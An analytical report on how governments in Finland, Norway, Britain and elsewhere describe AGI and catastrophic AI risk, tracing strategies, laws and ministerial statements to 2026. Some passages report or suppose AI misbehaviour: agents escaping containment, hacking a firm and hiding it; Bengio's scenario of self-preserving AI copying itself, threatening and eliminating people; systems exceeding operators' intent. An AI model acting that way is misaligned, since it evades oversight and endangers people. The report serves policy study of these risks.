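# How National Policy-Makers See Catastrophic and Existential Risk from Artificial General Intelligence

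## What government documents mean by AGI and by catastrophic risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. Some governments expect AGI to bring economic growth, some officials have said it could kill everyone, and many governments have published AI strategies that never mention it.

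Official talk of extinction picked up after May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) records that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the sentence to the UN General Assembly that September. The statement gives no probability or date and does not specify which kind of AI it means, which probably made it easier to sign and repeat. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a later call by Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders for "a prohibition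 on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

### AGI and superintelligence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) uses a less demanding definition, AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It also quotes OpenAI's definition, which omits the word "cognitive" and so arguably includes physical labour. A system that could do every office job but no physical work would be AGI under Negele and colleagues' definition but perhaps not under OpenAI's.

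Negele and colleagues sort AGI milestones by the work a machine must master, which can be AI research, science in general, all cognitive work, or all work including physical work. They think a Nobel-level AI scientist, though it sounds harder to build, may arrive before a reliable AI office worker, because science could be an easier place to train a system than an ordinary workplace, where much of the know-how is unwritten. Two officials could therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart only because they define the term differently.

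Officials often don't specify what would count as AGI. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission wrote of a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities" on complex and diverse tasks, but gave no test for when a match has occurred. In the annual defence act, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". That section, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), ends with a short list of definitions that doesn't include AGI.

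Superintelligence normally means AI that greatly surpasses people in all or nearly all domains. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, applies the word to any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. Most other authors would call that AGI. The summary also gives a second test, the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Since September 2026, the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. A search for the word in American documents of late 2026 will therefore return texts about vastly superhuman machines, human-level machines and ordinary chatbots.

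### How bad is a catastrophe?

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, though definitions of "very large" vary widely. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law counts such an incident only if a frontier model was involved in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Frontier AI generally means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law identifies these models by the computing power used to train them, more than 10^26 operations, which avoids any argument about intelligence.

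In 2022, Congress defined global catastrophic risk on a much larger scale, as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide (US Code, govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). Many researchers would consider a million deaths a modest figure for such an event, yet that is 20,000 times California's threshold. A statement that a government "takes catastrophic AI risk seriously" therefore tells readers very little unless they know which law the speaker had in mind.

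Existential risk is more extreme than catastrophic risk. Congress defined it only as the potential for human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Druzin and colleagues adopt, adds the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential, which would cover a world where people survive but live forever under a tyranny they can't overthrow. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has the loosest official definition. It includes severe damage to human well-being on a global scale, which might cover a bad enough recession.

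### The range of outcomes

Economic gain is at the mild end, followed by disruption of work, often from the same application. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are exposed to general-purpose AI. A job is exposed if AI can do or assist with some of its tasks, so these figures are not a forecast of unemployment. Economists disagree about the consequences, largely because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

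Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack or a biological attack. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its makers or users. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended.

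Loss of control is the main worry about misaligned systems, though someone could also cause it deliberately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They treat separately a "passive" form, in which people gradually lose control by handing over so many decisions, without any machine resisting. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. In California's phrase, those models evaded the control of their developer, but under Bengio, Clare and colleagues' definition the episode would count only if nobody could readily have stopped them.

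Extinction is the most severe outcome in the range. Politicians who mention it usually have in mind either an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, but they rarely say which.

### Why researchers disagree

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio argues that self-preservation can emerge in an autonomous system without anyone asking for it, because continuing to exist helps the system achieve almost any long-term goal. Since people may want to switch it off, the system would serve its goal by copying itself across the internet, persuading or threatening people, and eventually, once robots had made it independent of them, eliminating them, perhaps with a new virus. Fast progress would make this risk worse. An AI as good at AI research as the best few people in a laboratory could run as hundreds of thousands of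 parallel workers, and some experts think the step from AGI to superintelligence might then take between a few months and a few years. Bengio adds that no one has a highly reliable technique for designing AI that is guaranteed to be safe.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, a loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so. Some experts doubt this will happen because they think AI will never acquire the capabilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. ITU's report cites an Apple study in which reasoning models faltered as problems became more complex. Sceptics read this as a sign that bigger language models won't lead to general intelligence.

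Neither camp can derive a probability from its argument. The best-known numbers come from a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, which Bengio cites. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was asked. In July, the United Nations (2026) released a preliminary report from its scientific panel on AI, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that nobody can currently guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is a weak claim, because it is compatible with a risk of one in ten and with a risk of one in a million.

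Doubts about capability have held up less well than doubts about motive. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, and that the sustained autonomy needed for a loss of control was not yet feasible. By December agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, but few people would now dismiss the subject as distant speculation. In 2019, a government strategy could respectably treat AGI as remote. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, recalled in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning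 around 2050".

### Four questions for every document

These documents differ widely, but four questions make them comparable: whether the document names or at least describes AGI, what worst outcome it mentions, what likelihood or date it gives for that outcome, and what planning commitment follows. A planning commitment here means an action with at least one of a responsible body, a budget, a legal duty or a date.

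A government document might read, "By 2035 machines as capable as people at most work could slip out of human control, and the Interior Ministry will publish a response plan by March 2028." This invented sentence describes AGI without naming it, so a keyword search would miss it. The worst outcome it mentions is loss of control, not extinction. It gives a date, 2035, but no probability, only "could". The commitment is real because it has a ministry and a deadline. If the second half were "and the government will remain vigilant", the sentence would contain no commitment, but its description of AGI, worst outcome and date would be the same.

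### What the evidence can show

How much weight the answers deserve depends on the kind of document they come from. Ministries with different interests have to approve a national strategy. A sentence about extinction stays in only if nobody with a veto removes it, so its absence may mean only that somebody with a veto objected.

Von der Leyen said at a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. Urgency helps to win money at such events, so even if she was sincere, the remark is poor evidence that the Commission's staff were planning on that date.

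Anonymous surveys come closer to what people privately believe, but their results depend heavily on wording, as the spread in the researchers' answers shows. They also don't measure what respondents would do or pay for.

Budgets and laws are the best evidence of a government's priorities because they take money and political effort. Congress named two co-chairs for its Pentagon committee and required it to meet every three months and report by January 31, 2027. This is clearly a planning commitment, though only to study the issue, and the committee's mandate lapses at the end of 2027.

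A government document that doesn't mention AGI is the hardest kind of evidence to interpret, because its drafters may be very worried about the danger but dislike the term. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people, including members of Congress, in the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants broadly agreed that more autonomous and general systems could threaten national security, but they found "AGI" so ambiguous that many preferred to discuss specific capabilities, such as automating research. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded and co-hosted the event, so the participants were not a typical group of officials.

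Some documents cover AI under a broader heading. The US Code, for example, doesn't mention AI in its examples of global catastrophic threats, but it lists "emerging technologies" alongside threats such as pandemics and supervolcanoes. Some of the government's thinking is also not made public. Congress allowed the Pentagon committee to put part of its findings in a classified annex.

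## Finland and Norway, 2017 to 2026

Finland published one of the first national AI strategies in October 2017, and Norway's government published its own in January 2020. Officials in both countries wanted to use AI to improve factories, clinics and public services, and they could reasonably regard AGI as decades away. Between the two publications, a master's student at the University of Oslo asked how strategies like these would affect how governments later dealt with AGI. Events since then allow a partial answer.

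### Strategies for growth and welfare

A working group appointed by Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment wrote the country's strategy, *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The ministry summed up the vision as "a prosperous and healthy Finland", with strong growth and more people in work. The group made eight proposals, none of which concerns general AI. FCAI's *The Finnish government AI will be the new normal* lists them: use AI to make companies more competitive, use data in every sector, speed up AI adoption, attract top experts, invest boldly, build the world's best public services, find new ways for organisations to work together, and make Finland a frontrunner.

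The ministry's summary mentions one problem that AI itself would cause, a transformation of work that needed "a proper response". The other danger was falling behind, because the race to use AI "has started". According to Digital Watch's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposals included a centre of excellence for AI research, a master's degree in AI and easier visas for foreign experts. The strategy was part of a wider government programme, which NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries* describes as aiming to make AI and robotics the cornerstones of success for Finnish companies. An economy ministry ran the programme, so its focus on economic problems is not very surprising.

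Other Finns in and around the government had heard of more dramatic possibilities. Finland.fi's *Finland is making the most of artificial intelligence*, an article on the country's official promotional website, told foreign readers that "sooner or later, intelligent machines will think, learn and react like human beings". This describes AGI without naming it, but the only consequence the article mentioned was that people would escape tedious work and have more time for creative tasks. Nick Bostrom told a Finnish business festival in 2018 that people must act now to stop a future superintelligence from getting rid of them. SHIFT, which ran the festival, also noted that a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry had listed AI among the leading existential risks. Another ministry, meanwhile, was planning for AI as a source of jobs.

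In the foreword to the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the minister wrote that the future was hard to predict, but that Norway could expect an ageing population, climate change and more globalisation. The minister wrote that the country would have to work "smarter and more efficiently" to maintain its level of welfare, and that AI would help.

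In the same foreword, the Norwegian government raised the possibility that an autonomous system would make choices that people object to and that do harm "in a worst-case scenario". A generous reading is that this describes misalignment at the scale of a single decision, such as wrongly refusing someone a benefit. The minister gave no likelihood or date, and offered transparency, explainability and cautious testing as guiding principles. These are sensible for software that a caseworker can switch off, but would help much less with a system that was trying to avoid being switched off, which is the case Bengio worries about.

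The practical plans were mostly about skills and research. *Developing and leveraging AI*, a chapter of the Norwegian government's strategy, promised overviews of AI courses, more digital skills in schools from the primary years, and a basic introduction to AI for the general population. It also cited the growth of research and development in information technology, from 8 billion kroner in 2007 to 18 billion in 2017. Those figures cover the whole field and are not adjusted for inflation, so they are a poor guide to spending on AI and do not show how much went to AI safety.

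### Evjen's study of how policy-makers saw AGI

*Shaping the future* (Evjen, 2018) examined how Finnish and Norwegian policy-makers perceived AGI and its long-term consequences, and what their visions and perceived risks implied about how best to approach it. Evjen compared one proposed national strategy from each country, conducted nine interviews, and reviewed other publications and legislation. Norway's government had not yet written its own strategy, so the Norwegian text was probably *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities, Challenges and a Plan for Norway*, published in 2018 by the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises parliament.

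Her method was abductive, meaning she moved back and forth between her material and existing theories until she had an explanation that fitted both. The theories came from futures studies and from research on how science and society shape each other. An abductive method suits a subject on which officials had written very little, because the researcher can follow up an unexpected remark with a theory she hadn't planned to use. The drawback is that she began with no prediction that the interviews could have refuted.

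Evjen concluded that the strategies contained visions of the future that would influence how policy-makers understood and handled AGI. She drew five pieces of advice from the study, which give some idea of what she thought was missing.

Governments should pay attention to how AI is developed as well as how it is used. The Finnish ministry's short summary of its strategy illustrates the emphasis on use, referring to the "utilisation" of AI three times. A government that plans only for use accepts the technology as developers make it, but many of the worries about AGI concern how they build and train it.

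Evjen also advised policy-makers to choose their words about AI and its risks carefully. The word "race", for example, makes any delay for testing sound like losing. She recommended humility about complex and uncertain risks, and wanted governments to include social scientists in deliberation and development. Finally, she recommended including future generations, who would need someone to represent them. Finland was better placed than most countries to try this, because its parliament has had a Committee for the Future since the 1990s.

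None of this advice depends on AGI being near, which is a strength. But it isn't a planning commitment, since a ministry could claim to have followed all of it without spending anything or appointing anyone.

Nine interviews can show that some interviewees hold a view, and can reveal reasoning that never appears in a published strategy, but they are a poor basis for comparing two countries. Suppose a fifth of the relevant officials in each country took AGI seriously, and a researcher interviewed five at random in one country and four in the other. She would have a 47% chance of finding at least one such official in one country and none in the other, and so reporting a national difference that doesn't exist. Real interviewees are also not a random sample, since people who agree to talk to a student about AGI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

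A larger sample would not necessarily fix this. Hautala and Ahlqvist (2022) interviewed 26 people about the future of AI in Finland and Singapore, but these were practitioners working with AI, so their answers don't show what officials think. The two strategies show better than the interviews what people were willing to propose in public, but not whether those people privately feared something worse. Finland and Norway also differ in EU membership, oil wealth and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of any contrast. Everything in the study also predates ChatGPT.

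### How an imagined future could steer policy

Evjen argued that current frameworks would "direct the course" of how policy-makers handle AGI in the future.

The drafters of a strategy describe a future they want it to bring about. That choice determines which problems count as AI problems. If they describe thriving companies, a shortage of data scientists counts, but a machine that escapes control does not. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach described the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany as a hybrid of policy and discourse, in which governments offer an imagined future, allocate resources and set rules at the same time. Money and posts go to the problems that count, and the people hired become the government's AI experts and help write the next strategy. If AGI then arrives, the ministry has long experience of encouraging companies to adopt AI but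 very little other experience with it. The step from hiring to the next strategy is an inference that neither Evjen nor Bareis and Katzenbach made, but the Finnish case can be used to check it.

Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment closed its first AI programme in 2019 with a final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence*. A second programme, Artificial Intelligence 4.0, came later. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a 2024 survey and interviews, finds that Finland's current digital roadmap builds on both programmes and includes measures to support AI development and uptake. The roadmap runs to 2030. If so, a vision from 2017 will have influenced policy for thirteen years by the time it ends.

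Despite this continuity, the early vision may not have caused the later policy. Finland had economic reasons to encourage AI in both 2017 and 2024. The European Commission is another influence. In *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, af Malmborg (2021) found that it profoundly affects Nordic AI policy by framing the issue for national governments, including Norway's, although Norway is outside the EU. In an interview with the University of Agder, af Malmborg described the framing as a story in which Europe lags behind China and the US and must invest heavily to catch up. Politicians who accept the story see AI as inevitable and leave control of it to the market and EU regulation.

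The dates help to separate these explanations. Finland's strategy appeared about six months before the Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, so Finland can't have copied its original vision from that document. Norway's government wrote its strategy later, when it could borrow the Commission's framing. EU influence may therefore explain more about Norway's strategy than about Finland's. Af Malmborg's account only partly conflicts with Evjen's, because in both a vision of the future shapes policy, though af Malmborg traces that vision to the EU.

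In 2023 the Finland Futures Research Centre (2023), part of the University of Turku, presented an initiative by the futures researcher Osmo Kuusi to write to the foreign ministry about the risks of moving from narrow AI to AGI. The ministry would then take the matter to the United Nations. The centre's presentation listed global governance, AGI's "initial conditions" and public awareness as the most critical issues. The initiative contradicts a strong version of Evjen's claim, which would predict that nobody in either country addressed AGI. Because it came from researchers and was not government policy, it is compatible with a weaker version, in which early visions shape what ministries work on but don't stop outsiders from worrying about something else.

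In his *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, Norway's prime minister said that "as a government, we have to think about control". He organised his remarks around knowledge, opportunities, control and research, and welcomed a Professor Russell, almost certainly Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrollable AI. The prime minister expressed concern but gave no probability or date and named no responsible body.

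### Norway's scenarios for AGI and superintelligence

The Norwegian Board of Technology made the clearest break with the earlier visions in May 2025, when it began a project on what AGI could mean for Norway. Its *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence* uses the usual definition of AGI and gives rapid advances in generative AI as the reason for acting. The Board led the project itself, and its project pages name no outside commissioner. Progress in the technology therefore seems to have put AGI on a public body's agenda, which the 2020 strategy had not done.

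The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Scenarios for artificial general intelligence* set out a plan to produce a working definition, a short report and a set of scenarios covering areas such as research, healthcare, public administration and national security. An expert group would contribute, and ordinary citizens would join workshops. The Board noted that some experts expect AGI within a few years while others think it needs major scientific breakthroughs. It took no side and argued that Norway should prepare either way.

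While that project was running, the Board (Teknologirådet in Norwegian) and Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) published *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (2025). It describes four versions of the year 2030, which differ in who controls superintelligence. All four take as a premise, not a forecast, that superintelligence exists by then, following an intelligence explosion and amid a race between the US and China.

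In one version, American and Chinese companies control the AI systems. Norway buys their services, and at first everyone is pleased because hospital queues shrink and municipalities use less energy. But the companies supply the systems "as is" and reveal little about how the systems work. Human rights law binds states but places no direct duties on companies. As Norway becomes dependent on the systems, its citizens' rights come to depend on the terms of a contract, and Norwegian courts have no jurisdiction over the systems that shape decisions about those citizens.

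In the version where states are in control, Norway spends part of its Oil Fund on a national AI company and builds a superintelligence. Both the welfare state and surveillance improve enormously, and police intervene before people commit serious crimes. There is a new supervisory authority and an ethics council, but people find it increasingly hard to overrule the system's recommendations, and power gradually shifts from parliament and the courts to the government.

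The scenario "Global control" begins when American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their superintelligences have been communicating with each other. The two systems then make identical scientific breakthroughs using confidential data from both countries. Alarmed, the great powers agree to slow down, partly roll back their most advanced models, and forbid systems to rewrite their own code or take over military capabilities without human involvement. Norway appoints an AI ambassador, tries to mediate, and works with its neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence".

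In the remaining version, nobody is in control. Open and leaked models are everywhere. One system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and people use the same model to make resistant bacteria. Some researchers suspect that the systems deliberately maintain some chaos to preserve their own freedom to act. The state can no longer protect anyone's rights, and people who can afford private protection buy it.

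None of these scenarios ends in extinction, although an earlier chapter covers the extinction debate at some length. The choice is understandable, as extinction would leave human rights lawyers little to analyse. However, Norwegian politicians who read only the scenarios will see loss of control presented mainly as a breakdown of law and order.

The review of the evidence has some mistakes that matter for how officials perceive the risk. The sentence about extinction, pandemics and nuclear war comes from the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which did not call for a pause in AI development. Teknologirådet and NIM attribute it to the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. The large survey of AI researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every possible task. Teknologirådet and NIM report these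 figures as a forecast for most kinds of tasks, so the researchers expected faster progress than a Norwegian reader would gather.

The report's account of the speed of recent progress has held up better. It notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly an hour of human work in early 2025. Three more doublings would bring this to about eight hours by the end of 2026, and agents have kept pace.

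The report's six conclusions are broad, for example that dependence on commercial systems would weaken national security, that state control could make the state too powerful, and that countries will need to cooperate. None gives a ministry a task, a budget or a deadline. The authors are plainly most comfortable with global control, under which rights might survive roughly as they are now. That future depends on the great powers choosing restraint, so Norway's parliament can do less to bring it about than it can for the other futures.

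The Norwegian Board of Technology gave October 2026 as the end date for its separate AGI project. In late November 2026, the Board's English list of publications included the superintelligence report and a guide to technology trends for parliament, but no report on AGI scenarios. Such a report may exist only in Norwegian.

Others in Norway have tried to offer their own vision. *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview published by the Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE), describes "Ten AI Commandments" from Langsikt, an independent think tank. Langsikt modelled them on the Ten Oil Commandments of 1971, a set of principles for governing Norway's new oil wealth. The oil principles are a strong Norwegian precedent for Evjen's idea, since they came early and Norwegians still cite them half a century later. But the Norwegian state could decide who drilled in its waters in 1971,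 and it has no comparable control over AI models that American and Chinese companies train abroad.

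## Britain from the 2021 AI strategy to the 2026 superintelligence bill

Britain is better placed than Norway, which depends on models trained in other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British state institute tests leading models before companies release them. British ministers have also been writing about AGI since 2021, which makes it possible to trace their wording from Boris Johnson's government to Andy Burnham's.

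### Johnson and Sunak

The *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan published by Boris Johnson's government in September 2021, was mostly about making the UK a "science and innovation superpower". In a passage on safety, the government wrote that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would mean for Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" means misaligned. Few governments were so direct at the time. The most extreme risk in Norway's 2020 strategy was that an autonomous system might make a harmful choice.

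The strategy mentions AGI, but it describes no outcome worse than "unforeseeable changes" and gives no date more specific than "long term". It proposed only limited action. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks accurately, which included finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Ministers would use the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them block company takeovers, against a few worrying actors. Central government would consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". Naming the Office for AI is just enough to make this a planning commitment, but there was no budget or deadline to judge the office against.

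Rishi Sunak's government said much more. In October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, his science ministry published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, which covered loss of control alongside misuse and harms to society. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which a company launches a system that appears to be AGI. The office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from badly controlled future systems, but noted that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely. In a speech that week, Sunak said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme and unlikely cases, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet.

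This British assessment described the likelihood in words rather than numbers, which is little help to a minister deciding how much to spend.

By then officials mostly wrote about frontier AI instead of AGI. The newer term is practical because frontier models exist and an institute can test them. But it only means the best current models, so a government that plans around it never has to decide when AI has become general enough to need a different plan.

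At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, but not AGI or extinction, and it gives no probability or date. The signatories promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, as they did in Seoul and Paris. Both the United States and China had to accept the text, so it probably shows the least that everyone could agree on, which makes the inclusion of "catastrophic" notable.

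The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a research review that Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The review gives ministers who know little about AI a common account of the evidence, but they still have to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

Sunak's most lasting commitment was the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models for harmful capabilities before and after their release. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes it as the first state-sponsored organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. A permanent institute with staff and a budget is a far firmer commitment than anything in the 2021 strategy, but it can't order companies to do anything.

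### Starmer's government turns to growth

Labour won the July 2024 election with a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that month. Rough found that, as of October 2026, the government had introduced no such law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power. The government set out a new legislative programme in May 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026) reproduces its alphabetical list of bills, which begins with a Civil Aviation Bill and therefore does not include an Artificial Intelligence Bill.

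The main AI document of these years was the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Its fifty recommendations are mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, and include a target of increasing public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Clifford worried most that Britain would fall behind the United States and China, but he also recommended that ministers continue to support the AI Safety Institute. The government gave dates for most of the actions, which makes this a much better plan than the 2021 strategy, but nearly all of the dates are for actions meant to promote growth.

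A month later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). They said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and critics saw the two decisions together as a retreat from safety. That is at most half right for catastrophic risk, because the work the institute gave up concerned much lesser harms and its researchers continued to study loss of control.

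By late 2025 the government had an agreed line on AGI. A peer asked what powers ministers were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the science ministry, Lloyd (2025) replied that there was considerable debate about AGI and superintelligence but "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan (2025), then a junior minister, gave an MP the same sentence in another written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Narayan added that AI might bring new risks that the country needed to prepare for, and that the institute's role was to build the evidence.

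In 2021, Johnson's government said it took the risk from misaligned AGI seriously. Starmer's government later said it took seriously the possibility that someone would build AGI, which does not imply that it considered AGI dangerous.

### Burnham's tipping point

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, a seat at the Cabinet table. After AI agents caused several embarrassing incidents, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the Commons on 7 September, that agents had taken consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended", in cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, roughly a fivefold increase each year. The newest models were well ahead of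 that trend. The government responded with plans for a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents.

For the next two months, ministers struggled to settle on a message. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later a Foreign Office minister replied to Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had asked about talks with other governments on the dangers of superintelligence. The minister mentioned "serious risks" and Britain's existing sector regulators but avoided the word superintelligence (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

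In Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), Narayan called for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". A week later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even on which risks they should address. Narayan then gave a speech at Imperial College, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), in which he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that Britain was crossing into "the age of super intelligence". Two weeks earlier, the US administration had adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so he may have meant only AI in general.

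The tone changed on 30 November, when Burnham read the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, two passages from a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain whether AI might come to build better AI without human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. It believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful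 systems.

Burnham concluded that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. Under these, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

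This went further on the four questions than any earlier British government statement. Burnham described a specific route to loss of control, although he did not use the term AGI or mention extinction. He gave no probability, but he told MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Johnson's ministers, by contrast, had thought of AGI as a long-term matter. Burnham also named a responsible body and an international deadline.

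The Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million. The new money covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, as well as the testing of frontier models, and the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much goes to each. A cyberattack, apparently aided by AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AI-assisted crime is a different problem from AI that improves itself, and a government could spend the whole £500 million sensibly on the first without being better prepared for the second.

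The first guardrail requires that "AI does what we want", but the institute had just told Burnham that nobody can prove this for more powerful systems. Taken literally, the guardrail would require companies to stop before they built such systems, which he did not ask them to do. He may instead have meant it as an aspiration, but every laboratory already shares it.

### What MPs believe, and what they will sign

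Ministers' statements don't show what most politicians think. The best early evidence is a YouGov poll of 108 MPs from May 2023, which Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes. It found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. With a sample of this size, the first figure could be off by about nine percentage points and the second by about seven, but we can still safely conclude that most MPs did not think they understood these implications.

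The poll asked about jobs, fairness, disinformation and the speed of development. It is poor evidence of MPs' views on catastrophic risk, since an MP could be optimistic about AI in hospitals and still fear a superintelligence. YouGov also finished polling on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so almost all of the MPs answered before the subject became prominent. Voters then replaced about half of the MPs in 2024.

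ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, briefs politicians one at a time about the risk of extinction and asks them to sign a public statement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author reported that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

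Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclosed all this and concluded that ControlAI deserves more funding. Anyone can check the number of signatories against the names, but the conversion rate depends on ControlAI's own records.
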